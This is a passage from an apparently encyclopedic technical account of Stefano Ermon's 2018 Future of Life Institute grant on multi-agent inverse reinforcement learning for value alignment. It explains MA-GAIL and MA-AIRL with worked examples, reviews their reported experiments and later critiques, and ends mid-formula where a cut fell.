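# Stefano Ermon's project on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment

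## The 2018 grant and the methods available when it began

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the goals that would explain recorded behaviour. It is relevant to value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act on human values, because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down as a formula. Most early work in the field dealt with a single agent. In 2018 Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed extending IRL to several agents that respond to one another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on the risks of powerful technology, recommended a $100,000 grant for the project, titled "Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning".

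Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) announced the grant on 25 July 2018 as one of ten, with money from Elon Musk. The awards ranged from $78,289 to $276,000, and Ermon's was the second smallest. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) states that 181 teams applied, requesting a total of $47 million. The word "recommended" reflects the process described in the call for proposals, the Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). The Institute ran the peer review and then advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants.

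### What Ermon proposed

The call was for research relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, and it excluded work that would only make AI more capable. The Future of Life Institute's companion list, *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017), included efficient ways to learn goals from human demonstrations or feedback, since human input is slow and scarce. It also described value alignment in multi-agent settings as little studied, and suggested research on how the behavior of learning agents stabilizes in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

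Ermon's abstract, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), begins with the difficulty of writing down goals by hand. With several agents, the designer "has to balance between individual gain and overall social utility". For example, if cars merging onto a motorway are each rewarded for their own speed, none gives way, but if they are all rewarded for average traffic flow, one may wait on the slip road indefinitely. People merge tolerably well without anyone having specified the right balance, so Ermon proposed learning it from them.

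The abstract sets four objectives:

- imitate observed human behaviour and interactions;
- recover rewards that explain complex strategic behaviour, so that artificial agents can reason about people and coexist with them safely;
- make the techniques interpretable;
- deal with irrational agents, so as to maximise safety.

The project's aims are not equally developed. The abstract covers interpretability in three words ("develop interpretable techniques") and gives no test for whether the project achieved it. The aim concerning irrational agents is more specific than it may look. A method that assumes people always act in their own best interest will treat every mistake as a preference, and a machine that serves those preferences will try to satisfy the mistaken ones too.

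### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. The reward function assigns this number to each state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between zero and one.

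An agent's behavior depends on its reward function, so a designer who leaves something important out of it may get an agent that behaves badly in that respect. In IRL, the designer instead supplies demonstrations, which are recorded states and actions of agents called experts, and the method looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense.

Too many reward functions qualify. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any behaviour whatever. That case is easy to exclude, but a subtler one is not. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s' as follows:

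r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose a delivery robot at a depot can either drive home empty for a reward of 5, or collect a parcel for a reward of 0 and then deliver it at home for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, driving home empty is worth 5 and the parcel route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot collects the parcel. Now let the potential Φ be 2 at the depot, 20 while the robot holds the parcel, and 0 at home.

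| Move | Original reward r | Shaping term | New reward r' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive home empty | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Collect the parcel | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Deliver the parcel | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |

Driving home empty is now worth 3, and the parcel route is worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both totals have dropped by 2, the value of Φ at the depot, because the Φ terms for the states in between cancel, so the robot behaves as before. But someone who read the new rewards as the robot's values would conclude that it strongly likes collecting parcels and strongly dislikes delivering them.

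Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes the optimal policy, and that no other added term is guaranteed to leave it unchanged. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the best-known paper in Ermon's line of work, that the difficulty remains when there are several agents.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, deals with a different weakness, the assumption that experts never err. It supposes that better behaviour is exponentially more likely. Leaving aside chance in the environment, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to exp(total reward), so a sequence worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. In the example above, the robot would choose the parcel route about 55 times as often as the empty drive (e⁴ ≈ 55), and the occasional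 empty drive would no longer contradict the hypothesis. Formally, the method picks the reward function r that maximises

E_expert[r] − max over π of ( H(π) + E_π[r] )

where E denotes the expected total reward and H(π), the entropy of the policy π, measures how random its choices are. The experts should score well under r compared with the best that any policy could do, with some credit for randomness.

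The added realism does not help distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, since the two totals in the example differ by 4 under either reward and the odds stay at 55 to 1. The method also requires a great deal of computation, because each time it adjusts the reward estimate, it has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem to evaluate the second term.

### Several agents at once

The standard model for interacting agents is the Markov game. N agents share a state, each chooses an action, and the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i has its own reward function r_i, which may also depend on the actions of all the others.

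Because of that last feature, an agent has no single best policy. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor each get 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one person keeps right 70% of the time, keeping right is worth 0.7 on average to the other, and keeping left is worth 0.3. If the first person's habits change, the second person's best reply can change too. An agent learning in such a setting faces a changing environment, because the other agents are also learning.

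Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In the corridor, both people keeping right is one equilibrium and both keeping left is another. A third is for both to toss a coin and collide half the time, since neither side is better against someone who tosses a coin. An observer who watches two people keep right for a year learns that they would rather pass than collide, but can't tell whether either of them likes the right-hand side, because the habit may be pure convention. So multi-agent IRL has the shaping problem and a second one, which is that the same rewards can support several quite different patterns of behaviour.

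Nash equilibrium is also a poor model of experts who make mistakes. Yu and colleagues observe that it assumes agents never take a suboptimal action, an assumption that maximum entropy IRL was designed to drop. Ermon needed a different notion of sensible group behavior to meet his objective about irrational agents.

Earlier researchers had mostly avoided these difficulties by assuming that all agents shared one reward, that two players had exactly opposed rewards, or that each reward was a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

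### Imitation with a discriminator

Reproducing behaviour does not require inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to demonstrations by treating them as pairs of states and correct actions. Its weakness is that small errors take the agent to states the experts never visited, where it has no examples to follow, and the errors accumulate. *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, still lists behaviour cloning among the three most prominent approaches to imitation, along with IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Ermon published in 2016.

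GAIL trains two models against each other. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability, D, that a given state and action came from an expert. The policy acts in the environment, and its reward for each action rises with D, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as expert. The discriminator then trains again on the improved policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Because the policy trains in the environment, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. GAIL also avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

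The price is that the reward vanishes when training succeeds. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(s, a) = expert frequency / (expert frequency + learner frequency)

where the frequencies say how often each of them takes action a in state s. Say both reach a certain junction equally often, and the expert turns left there 80% of the time while the learner does so 40% of the time. Then D is 0.8/1.2, about 0.67, for left and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for right, and the policy gets a push towards the left. Once the learner also turns left 80% of the time, D is 0.5 for both turns. The same happens in every other state. A reward that is identical for all actions makes all policies equally good, so nobody could use the final discriminator to train a new agent or to find out what the expert wanted. Even the earlier values of 0.67 and 0.25 were mostly about the learner: they measured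 how far its habits still were from the expert's.

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended GAIL to Markov games. Ermon and Dorsa Sadigh, who won a separate grant in the same round, were two of its four authors. Their method, MA-GAIL, gives each agent its own discriminator, which compares that agent's actions with those of the corresponding expert. The policies then act together in the environment, and each trains on its discriminator's scores.

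The derivation starts from a multi-agent form of IRL, which looks for a reward for each agent under which the expert does well compared with any alternative policy, while the other experts keep their policies. Two simplifications turn this into a working algorithm. First, the theory assumes that the inferred rewards have only one equilibrium solution once a preference for high entropy has narrowed the choice. This can be awkward, as in the corridor, where the highest-entropy equilibrium is the coin toss. Second, each learner practises with the other learners, because the real experts are not available as partners during training. Song and colleagues show that, with the entropy term removed, perfect matching leads to the experts' policies whether the partners are experts or learners, but this does not guarantee that training achieves perfect matching.

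A user who knows something about the game can build that knowledge into the method. The centralised variant is for cooperative tasks and assumes that all agents share one reward. The decentralised variant assumes nothing about how the agents' rewards relate. The zero-sum variant is for two players with exactly opposed interests, and it uses the fact that an expert does at least as well against a learner as against another expert.

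### How well MA-GAIL imitated

Song and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simple simulated world of moving particles. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. The experts averaged −13.50 and random policies −128.13. With 400 demonstrated episodes, behaviour cloning scored −25.83, centralised MA-GAIL −15.30 and decentralised MA-GAIL −15.55. The researchers also applied ordinary GAIL to one agent at a time while the other agents ran on cloned behaviour. This scored −18.76 with 400 episodes but only −39.21 with 200, compared with −23.10 for centralised MA-GAIL with 200. Training the agents together evidently helped, and it helped more when there were fewer demonstrations.

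Results in competitive tasks are weaker. In a predator-prey game against cloned pursuers, prey from decentralised MA-GAIL averaged −85.00 and cloned prey averaged −93.20, but scores varied by 40 to 60 points between episodes. Over 100 episodes, a gap of 8 points is about one standard error, which is weak evidence of a difference.

The researchers also tried imperfect demonstrations. Two-legged walkers had to carry a long plank together, and the experts had learned to do so on flat ground with heavy weights. The learners got 10 of these demonstrations and then had to carry the plank over bumpy ground with lighter weights, where the experts' habits used too much force. Walkers trained by behaviour cloning failed in 39.8% of attempts and those trained by centralised MA-GAIL in 26.2%, mostly because the plank fell or bounced off. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the MA-GAIL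 walkers practised on the bumpy ground, whereas behaviour cloning involves no practice. Still, the result answers a fair worry that imitation can only work as well as the learner's environment matches the experts'.

The experts in these experiments were programs, not people, and either followed a formula or had trained on the true rewards, so the experiments only partly address Ermon's first objective. They also didn't test whether the algorithm could recover rewards. The paper's summary of the algorithm lists the discriminators among its outputs as learned "reward functions", but a year later Yu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on MA-GAIL, wrote that one cannot extract reward functions from the discriminators.

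### What the funding record shows

MA-GAIL preceded the project and laid the groundwork for it. Song and colleagues presented it at an ICLR workshop in 2018, before the Institute had announced any grants. They posted the full paper on 26 July 2018, one day after the announcement but before 1 September, the earliest start date allowed by the call for proposals.

It is unclear which of Ermon's two Future of Life Institute grants supported the paper, which Song and colleagues published that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference version, they thanked Toyota Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute without specifying a grant. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023) records the earlier award, $250,000 for reasoning methods with guarantees of accuracy. It belonged to the Institute's first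 round, for which the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 research teams in 2015. Slides by Ermon (2017), in *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, show that he was giving talks on that project in January 2017. The dates suggest that the paper credits the earlier grant, but its subject fits the later one much better.

Even less evidence connects the grant to MA-AIRL, the 2019 method that infers a reward for each agent. Yu and colleagues thank Toyota Research Institute, the US National Science Foundation, the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, Amazon AWS and Qualcomm, but not the Future of Life Institute. Ermon did continue to work publicly on the subject. At an ICML workshop that year, he gave an invited talk titled *Multi-agent Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ermon, 2019), which is nearly the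 same as the grant's title.

The Future of Life Institute required annual reports from its grantees, and in February 2019 it was still looking forward to results from the round. Its page for the *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* now marks the round as completed but lists no papers or reports under Ermon's project. MA-AIRL is therefore linked to the grant by investigator, subject and date, with no document showing that the grant paid for it.

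## 2019: how the method infers a reward for each agent

Maximum entropy IRL picks the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Yu and colleagues aimed to do the same for Markov games with multi-agent adversarial IRL (MA-AIRL). They first needed a formula for the probability of a joint action, which the standard equilibrium notions did not provide.

Nash equilibrium allows no mistakes, so one suboptimal move in the demonstrations is enough to rule out the true rewards. In the 1990s Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a looser concept, logistic quantal response equilibrium, in which an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected return). The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches the best reply. But the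 expected return depends on the other agents' policies, which depend in turn on this agent's policy, so the definition gives a set of equations to solve rather than a distribution that can be fitted directly.

Take the two people in the corridor, who each get 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. If each keeps right with probability p, quantal response equilibrium requires

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1)))

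With λ = 1, the only solution is p = 1/2. Two people who want to pass then behave exactly like two people who don't care, so watching them can't reveal whether they want to pass. When λ exceeds 2, there are three solutions, and the equation does not determine which one to choose.

### Replying in turn

The alternative that Yu and colleagues proposed is the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). Imagine that each agent holds a provisional action. In a fixed order, each looks at the others' current actions, written a_−i, and draws a new action of its own with probability

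P(a_i | a_−i) = exp(λ r_i(a_i, a_−i)) / Σ exp(λ r_i(a_i', a_−i))

where the sum runs over all the actions a_i' open to agent i. Every action always has some chance, so the process never gets stuck for good, and in the long run the joint actions settle into one distribution regardless of where they started. That distribution is the LSBRE. The turn-taking is only a device for defining it, since in the game itself everyone acts at once.

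In the corridor with λ = 1, suppose one person is keeping right. The other gets 1 for keeping right and 0 for keeping left, so they keep right with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. The two therefore pass 73.1% of the time. Neither side is favoured, so both keep right with probability 0.366 and both keep left with probability 0.366. If each tossed a coin instead, they would pass only half the time. From these probabilities, an observer can recover the difference in reward between passing and colliding, which is ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.

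The two people's actions are correlated because they take turns redrawing them. If both redrew at the same moment, each responding to the other's previous action, they would go back to passing half the time.

In computer science, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues had already proposed the long-run distribution of noisy best replies as a solution concept, with a player chosen at random to move each turn, in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010). They also measured how long the process takes to settle. In two-player coordination games like the corridor, that time grows exponentially with λ. At λ = 10, a person whose partner keeps right will step left about once in 22,000 turns. The LSBRE still gives both sides equal probability, but someone who watched for a thousand turns would most likely see only one of them. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination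 Games* (2011) says that when settling is this slow, the long-run distribution "loses its appeal as equilibrium concept". This is a problem for learning from people, because their conventions can easily last longer than the recording of their behavior.

### Working back from the last step

In a Markov game an action also affects what happens later. Yu and colleagues deal with this by starting at the final step. Nothing follows it, so each state is a one-round game, and the rewards determine its LSBRE as above. At the step before, a value Q_i takes the place of the reward in the formula:

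Q_i(now) = r_i(now) + expected value of [entropy of agent i's next choice + Q_i(next)]

This gives the LSBRE for that step, and the construction continues back to the beginning.

If the corridor is the last step, each person's expected reward there is 0.731. The model also counts randomness in an agent's favour, so it adds 0.582 for entropy, which measures how unpredictable each person's choice is given the other's. It then adds the total, 1.313, to the reward for an earlier action that leads there. A person modelled this way would therefore lean towards the corridor, despite its 27% risk of a collision, over a detour that gave a certain reward of 1 but left nothing to choose.

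### Fitting the rewards

Two theorems connect the equilibrium to an objective that a computer can optimise. In the first, Yu and colleagues treat the other agents' behaviour as part of one agent's environment and prove that this agent's LSBRE choices maximise its expected reward plus entropy. This brings its sequences of states and actions as close as possible to the maximum entropy model. Researchers can then use single-agent methods on each agent in turn.

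The second theorem is about estimation. The ideal method would choose the rewards that maximise the joint probability of the demonstrated actions, but in general the long-run distribution has no closed formula. There is a closed formula, at least within a single round, for the probability of one agent's action given the others' actions. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the product of these conditional probabilities instead. The statistician Julian Besag introduced this substitute in 1975 under the name pseudolikelihood.

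For two people who both keep right, the pseudolikelihood is 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534, whereas the joint probability is 0.366. The pseudolikelihoods of the four possible joint actions add up to 1.21, so they are not probabilities, but they still peak at the correct reward. Suppose that 731 of 1,000 recorded encounters are passes, split evenly between the two sides, and let w be the unknown reward for passing. The pseudolikelihood is largest when e^w/(1 + e^w) = 0.731, which again gives w = 1.

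Yu and colleagues prove that this works in general, in the sense that statisticians call consistency. As the number of independent demonstrations grows, the equation that sets the slope of the pseudolikelihood to zero has, with probability approaching 1, a solution that approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood. The equation can have other solutions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this one. It also doesn't bound the error for any finite number of demonstrations. If the two people always keep right, the demonstrations don't show how either would respond to someone on the left, so the fit doesn't determine the reward for that case.

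The theorem also requires the experts' behaviour to come from an LSBRE whose conditional probabilities match the formula used to define it. They match when all agents share one reward, as Yu and colleagues note, and more generally in potential games, where a single function gives what any agent would gain by switching actions. The long-run distribution in these games has a simple closed form, the Gibbs measure, as *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) explains. The conditional probabilities need not match the formula when agents have opposed interests.

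Suppose the corridor holds a pedestrian, who gets 1 for passing, and a pickpocket, who gets 1 for colliding. They pass 73.1% of the time right after the pedestrian's turn and collide 73.1% of the time right after the pickpocket's turn. No single distribution fits both cases. If the pickpocket moves last in each round and the records show the positions at the end of the round, 73.1% of the recorded encounters are collisions. Maximising the pseudolikelihood then correctly gives the pickpocket a reward of 1 for colliding, but it gives the pedestrian the same reward, the opposite of the pedestrian's true preference. If a random draw decides whose turn it is, the two pass half the time and both inferred rewards are zero.

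Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional probabilities may be incompatible. They cite research on dependency networks, a type of statistical model, which found that conditionals learned from a large dataset are nearly consistent with one another. This suggests that the method can imitate recorded behavior, but not that it infers what people value, since a model in which both people want to collide reproduces the records perfectly.

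### What fixing λ at 1 hides

After defining the equilibrium, Yu and colleagues set λ to 1 "without loss of generality". In a one-round game λ only ever multiplies the reward, so a reward of 2 with λ = 0.5 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 with λ = 1. (Over several steps the equivalence is not exact, because the entropy bonus in their definition does not scale with λ.)

The method cannot distinguish an agent that cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one that cares less but chooses carefully. This hardly matters for imitation, but it does for inferring values. Ermon's aims of balancing people's interests and dealing with irrational agents both depend on telling the two apart.

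Later researchers have tried to estimate both quantities. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) fits a separate λ for each of two players, along with their reward weights, from the long-run distribution of noisy best replies. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers rewards and rationality jointly in zero-sum games, but only if the overall size of the reward parameters is already known.

### Keeping a reward in the discriminator

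The algorithm itself comes from a single-agent method. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward from vanishing as it does in GAIL by giving the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. The algorithm supplies this value, and training the discriminator changes only the function f. At the junction where the expert turns left 80% of the time, D is again 0.5 for both turns once the learner does the same. But D can now be 0.5 only if exp(f) equals the policy's probability, so f is ln 0.8 for left and ln 0.2 for right. The difference of about 1.39 still reflects the expert's preference after the learner has matched the expert.

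That preference is still tied to the place where the expert learned it. It favours turning left at this junction, and would go on favouring it if the road on the left closed. So Fu and colleagues split the function in two:

f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They can account for the part of f that reflects where an action leads, so that g can represent the reward itself.

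Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under three strict conditions. The true reward and g must both depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and every pair of states must be connected by a chain in which neighbouring states share a predecessor. The last condition fails on a chessboard, for example, if a piece must move to an adjacent square at every step. The squares it can reach in one step from a white square are all black, and vice versa, so no chain connects the two colours. The condition holds if the piece can also stay where it is.

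In their experiments with small random environments of 16 states, a state-only g recovered the true reward, while a g that also took the action as input recovered a shaped version. In another test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a reused GAIL policy. But the restriction lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. In ordinary imitation on a simulated running cheetah, the unrestricted reward scored 1,839.8 and the state-only one scored 891.9.

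### One discriminator per agent

MA-AIRL gives each agent i a discriminator of the same form:

D_i = exp(f_i(s, a)) / (exp(f_i(s, a)) + q_i(a_i|s))

Now a is the joint action of all the agents and q_i is agent i's learned policy. Each f_i splits into a reward estimate g_i and a potential h_i as before. Training needs the expert demonstrations and a simulator of the game, and proceeds as follows:

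1. Run the current policies together and record what happens.
2. Draw samples of states and actions from these recordings and from the demonstrations.
3. For each agent, adjust g_i and h_i so that D_i rises on the expert samples and falls on the learners'.
4. For each agent, compute a reward from the discriminator and improve q_i by reinforcement learning.
5. Repeat until the policies and rewards stop changing, then output every q_i and g_i.

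The reward in step 4 is log D_i − log(1 − D_i), which simplifies to f_i − log q_i, the inferred reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The published algorithm also allows g_i alone as the reward, which omits the bonus. Without the bonus, a learner at the junction would tend towards always turning left, unless the reinforcement learning algorithm added some randomness.

The method also uses the learners' policies to estimate a sum needed to fit the maximum entropy model. The sum covers every possible sequence of states and actions. There are too many sequences to list, so the method samples likely ones from the learners' own play and reweights them. As in GAIL, this saves computation, but the estimate is only good if the learners already behave roughly as the current rewards imply. All the agents' policies and rewards therefore have to improve together.

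Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, describe MA-AIRL as sample-inefficient and tested only with small numbers of agents. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues, from Ermon's own group, list poor sample efficiency, unstable training and difficulty with many agents as problems with the techniques of the time.

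The single-agent guarantee about recovering the true reward does not apply here either, because g_i takes actions as inputs, so Yu and colleagues say only that the split mitigates shaping. Restricting g_i to states would be a serious limitation in a game, where rewards often depend on what several agents do together. A state-only reward can reflect a collision in the corridor only if the collision appears in the next state.

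### Independent policies

The theory and the algorithm differ most in their policies. In an LSBRE, each agent's action depends on the state and the other agents' actions, but the learned policy q_i(a_i|s) depends only on the state.

If the experts in the corridor follow the LSBRE with λ = 1, they both keep right with probability 0.366 and both keep left with the same probability. Two independent policies can't reproduce this. For the two outcomes to be equally likely, the policies' probabilities of keeping right must add up to 1, and then each outcome has a probability of at most 0.25. Learners trained on f_i − log q_i can settle only on the quantal response equilibrium, which LSBRE was meant to replace and in which each agent independently keeps right with probability 0.5.

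The method can still recover the rewards despite this failure, provided that the discriminator takes both actions as input. With coin-tossing learners, the best possible discriminator has exp(f) = 0.731 for passing and 0.269 for colliding, and the difference in f is still exactly 1. But Yu and colleagues describe the discriminator's input inconsistently. Their equations for the training objective use the joint action, while their listing of the algorithm writes both the discriminator and the reward estimate with agent i's own action only. In the corridor, experts and learners each keep right half the time, so a discriminator given only one person's action could not distinguish them, and the inferred reward would be the same for left and right.

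Liu, Zhou and colleagues criticise both MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020) for treating the agents' policies as independent. In their method, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and chooses its own based on that prediction. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that ignoring the dependencies between policies makes learning unstable.

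The independent form q_i(a_i|s) is more realistic for experts that act at the same moment without a shared signal, because they can't condition on one another's current actions. Merging drivers, for example, respond to where the other cars were a fraction of a second ago, and a sufficiently detailed state already contains that information. But such experts' demonstrations do not in general come from an LSBRE, so the consistency theorem does not apply to them.

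## From 2019: what the experiments showed

Yu and colleagues tested whether MA-AIRL's policies behave like the experts and whether its inferred rewards resemble the true ones. They used three tasks in the same particle world as the MA-GAIL tests. One was cooperative navigation, the landmark-covering task. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a particular landmark. In competitive keep-away, one agent heads for a target while an adversary tries to infer the target from the agent's movements and push the agent off course.

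The experts were again programs that had learned from the true rewards. Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL. They gave each method 200 demonstrations of 50 steps and started it from policies trained by behaviour cloning, without specifying whether the agents were cooperating or competing.

### Copying the experts

| Average return | Expert | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
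| Navigation | −43.195 | −47.515 | −52.810 | −391.314 |
| Communication | −12.712 | −12.727 | −12.811 | −125.825 |

In navigation, MA-GAIL scored 9.6 points below the experts and the new method, MA-AIRL, scored 4.3 below, reducing the shortfall by about 55%. The gain is real but small, since MA-GAIL had already covered 97% of the distance from random to expert play and MA-AIRL covered 99%. In communication, the two methods differ by less than 0.1, while the reported spread is about 1.6, so the result doesn't favour either.

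For keep-away, the researchers had one learned player play against one expert. An expert agent averages −6.804 against an expert adversary, −6.919 against MA-GAIL's adversary and −7.367 against MA-AIRL's. The last two scores differ by about one and a half times the reported spread. Yu and colleagues count the lower score as the better result, which is right if the measure is how well the adversary plays. It is less clearly the better imitation, because a perfect copy of the expert adversary would have produced −6.804, and MA-GAIL came closer to that.

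### Comparing inferred and true rewards

Yu and colleagues used two measures of correlation to check the rewards. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the numbers' ranks, so only their order matters. If four trajectories have true returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and inferred returns of 1, 2, 3 and 100, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.79.

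| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away (average) | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

For MA-GAIL, the researchers used the logarithm of the discriminator's output as the reward. In navigation, this signal correlated well with the true reward early in training but much less later, as the theory predicts. MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high throughout. The keep-away averages combine very different results for the two players. MA-AIRL's Spearman coefficient was 0.907 for the adversary but only 0.534 for the agent trying to reach the target.

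These correlations are the paper's main evidence that MA-AIRL recovers rewards, but they leave much untested. Yu and colleagues compared returns over whole trajectories, which can hide shaping. In the delivery robot example, the totals under the original and shaped rewards would correlate perfectly, even though the shaped reward makes delivering a parcel look highly undesirable.

Correlation also does not measure scale. If a method inferred one driver's rewards at ten times their true size, none of these figures would change, but a system that added up everyone's rewards would give that driver ten times the proper weight. Ermon's proposal had stressed the balance between individual gain and overall utility, and the experiments could not show whether MA-AIRL gets that balance right.

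The experiments did not use human demonstrators either. Yu and colleagues also did not train new policies on the inferred rewards in a changed environment, although they had named this as one advantage of inferring rewards.

### Training new agents on the inferred rewards

In 2020, Jeon and colleagues ran part of the missing test by training new policies on the inferred rewards, though in the same environment. Their method, MA-DAAC, keeps MA-AIRL's form of discriminator but changes the reinforcement learning. It reuses stored experience, and the agents share a network that learns which other agents matter to each agent's expected future rewards.

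They also tried two kinds of discriminator. A decentralised one receives only its own agent's observations and actions, and a centralised one receives information about all the agents. The table gives their scores for cooperative navigation with 200 demonstrations, where experts averaged −77.1 and random policies −178.6.

| Method | Discriminator | Original imitating policy | New policy trained on the inferred reward |
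|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL | Decentralised | −78.5 | −89.1 |
| MA-GAIL | Centralised | −80.0 | −186.3 |
| MA-AIRL | Decentralised | −78.8 | −70.6 |
| MA-AIRL | Centralised | −78.4 | −208.9 |
| MA-DAAC | Decentralised | −77.5 | −69.5 |
| MA-DAAC | Centralised | −79.3 | −152.1 |

All six imitating policies are about equally good, so MA-AIRL's advantage over MA-GAIL in copying behaviour disappeared in this implementation. The new policies range from better than the experts to worse than random. Good imitation is therefore very weak evidence that the reward behind it is usable.

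Jeon and colleagues suspect that MA-AIRL's centralised discriminator overfits to the learners' most recent behaviour. In the theory, each agent's reward depends on every agent's actions, but the rewards that worked best came from discriminators that ignored the other agents. MA-GAIL's decentralised discriminator also did better than the theory suggests, since enough of its signal remained to train a fairly good policy.

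The researchers could not reproduce the correlations from 2019. They say this may be due to several differences between the two implementations. For instance, they started from random policies, while Yu and colleagues started from cloned ones. They also found that rewards with a low correlation to the true ones could still produce expert behaviour. Reward shaping would have this effect, so a low correlation does not prove that a reward is useless for training.

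MA-DAAC's advantage was clearest with many agents and few demonstrations. In a task where eight stationary towers guide eight rovers, experts scored 123.9. With 50 demonstrations and decentralised discriminators, MA-DAAC scored 82.2, MA-AIRL 47.5 and MA-GAIL 41.0. With 200 demonstrations, the scores were closer, at 113.1, 108.5 and 104.9 in the same order. But new policies trained on the inferred rewards still differed widely, scoring 106.9, 84.5 and 58.0.

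### Real drivers and pilots

Ermon's group turned to human behaviour in 2020. Gruver and colleagues adapted MA-AIRL to settings where the number of agents is large and keeps changing. They learned one reward function for all agents, rather than one for each, with an extra input z that differs between agents. A second network estimates z from an agent's trajectory. For example, two drivers could have the same basic aims but different values of z because one is more impatient.

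The data were drone recordings of traffic on German motorways and US Federal Aviation Administration records of aircraft near airports. The researchers generated trajectories from the learned policies and measured their distance from the real ones. Adding z reduced the average displacement from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars (2%) and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft (11%). The gains were smaller at the end of the trajectory, where displacement fell from 5.68 to 5.61 metres for cars and from 808 to 785 metres for aircraft.

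Nobody knows the true reward function of a driver or a pilot, so the researchers could not compute correlations between learned and true rewards. They plotted the learned reward around a car and saw that it reflected an aim to change lanes. That makes the reward plausible, but many other rewards would look plausible too. The displacement figures measure only the policies, and Jeon and colleagues had found that policies were a poor guide to the rewards.

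### Modelling how agents' actions depend on one another

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, addressed a limitation of MA-AIRL, whose learned policies choose their actions independently. A copula is a statistical tool that separates the way variables depend on one another from the way each behaves alone. With it, the joint policy of N agents becomes

π(a_1, …, a_N | s) = π_1(a_1|s) × … × π_N(a_N|s) × c

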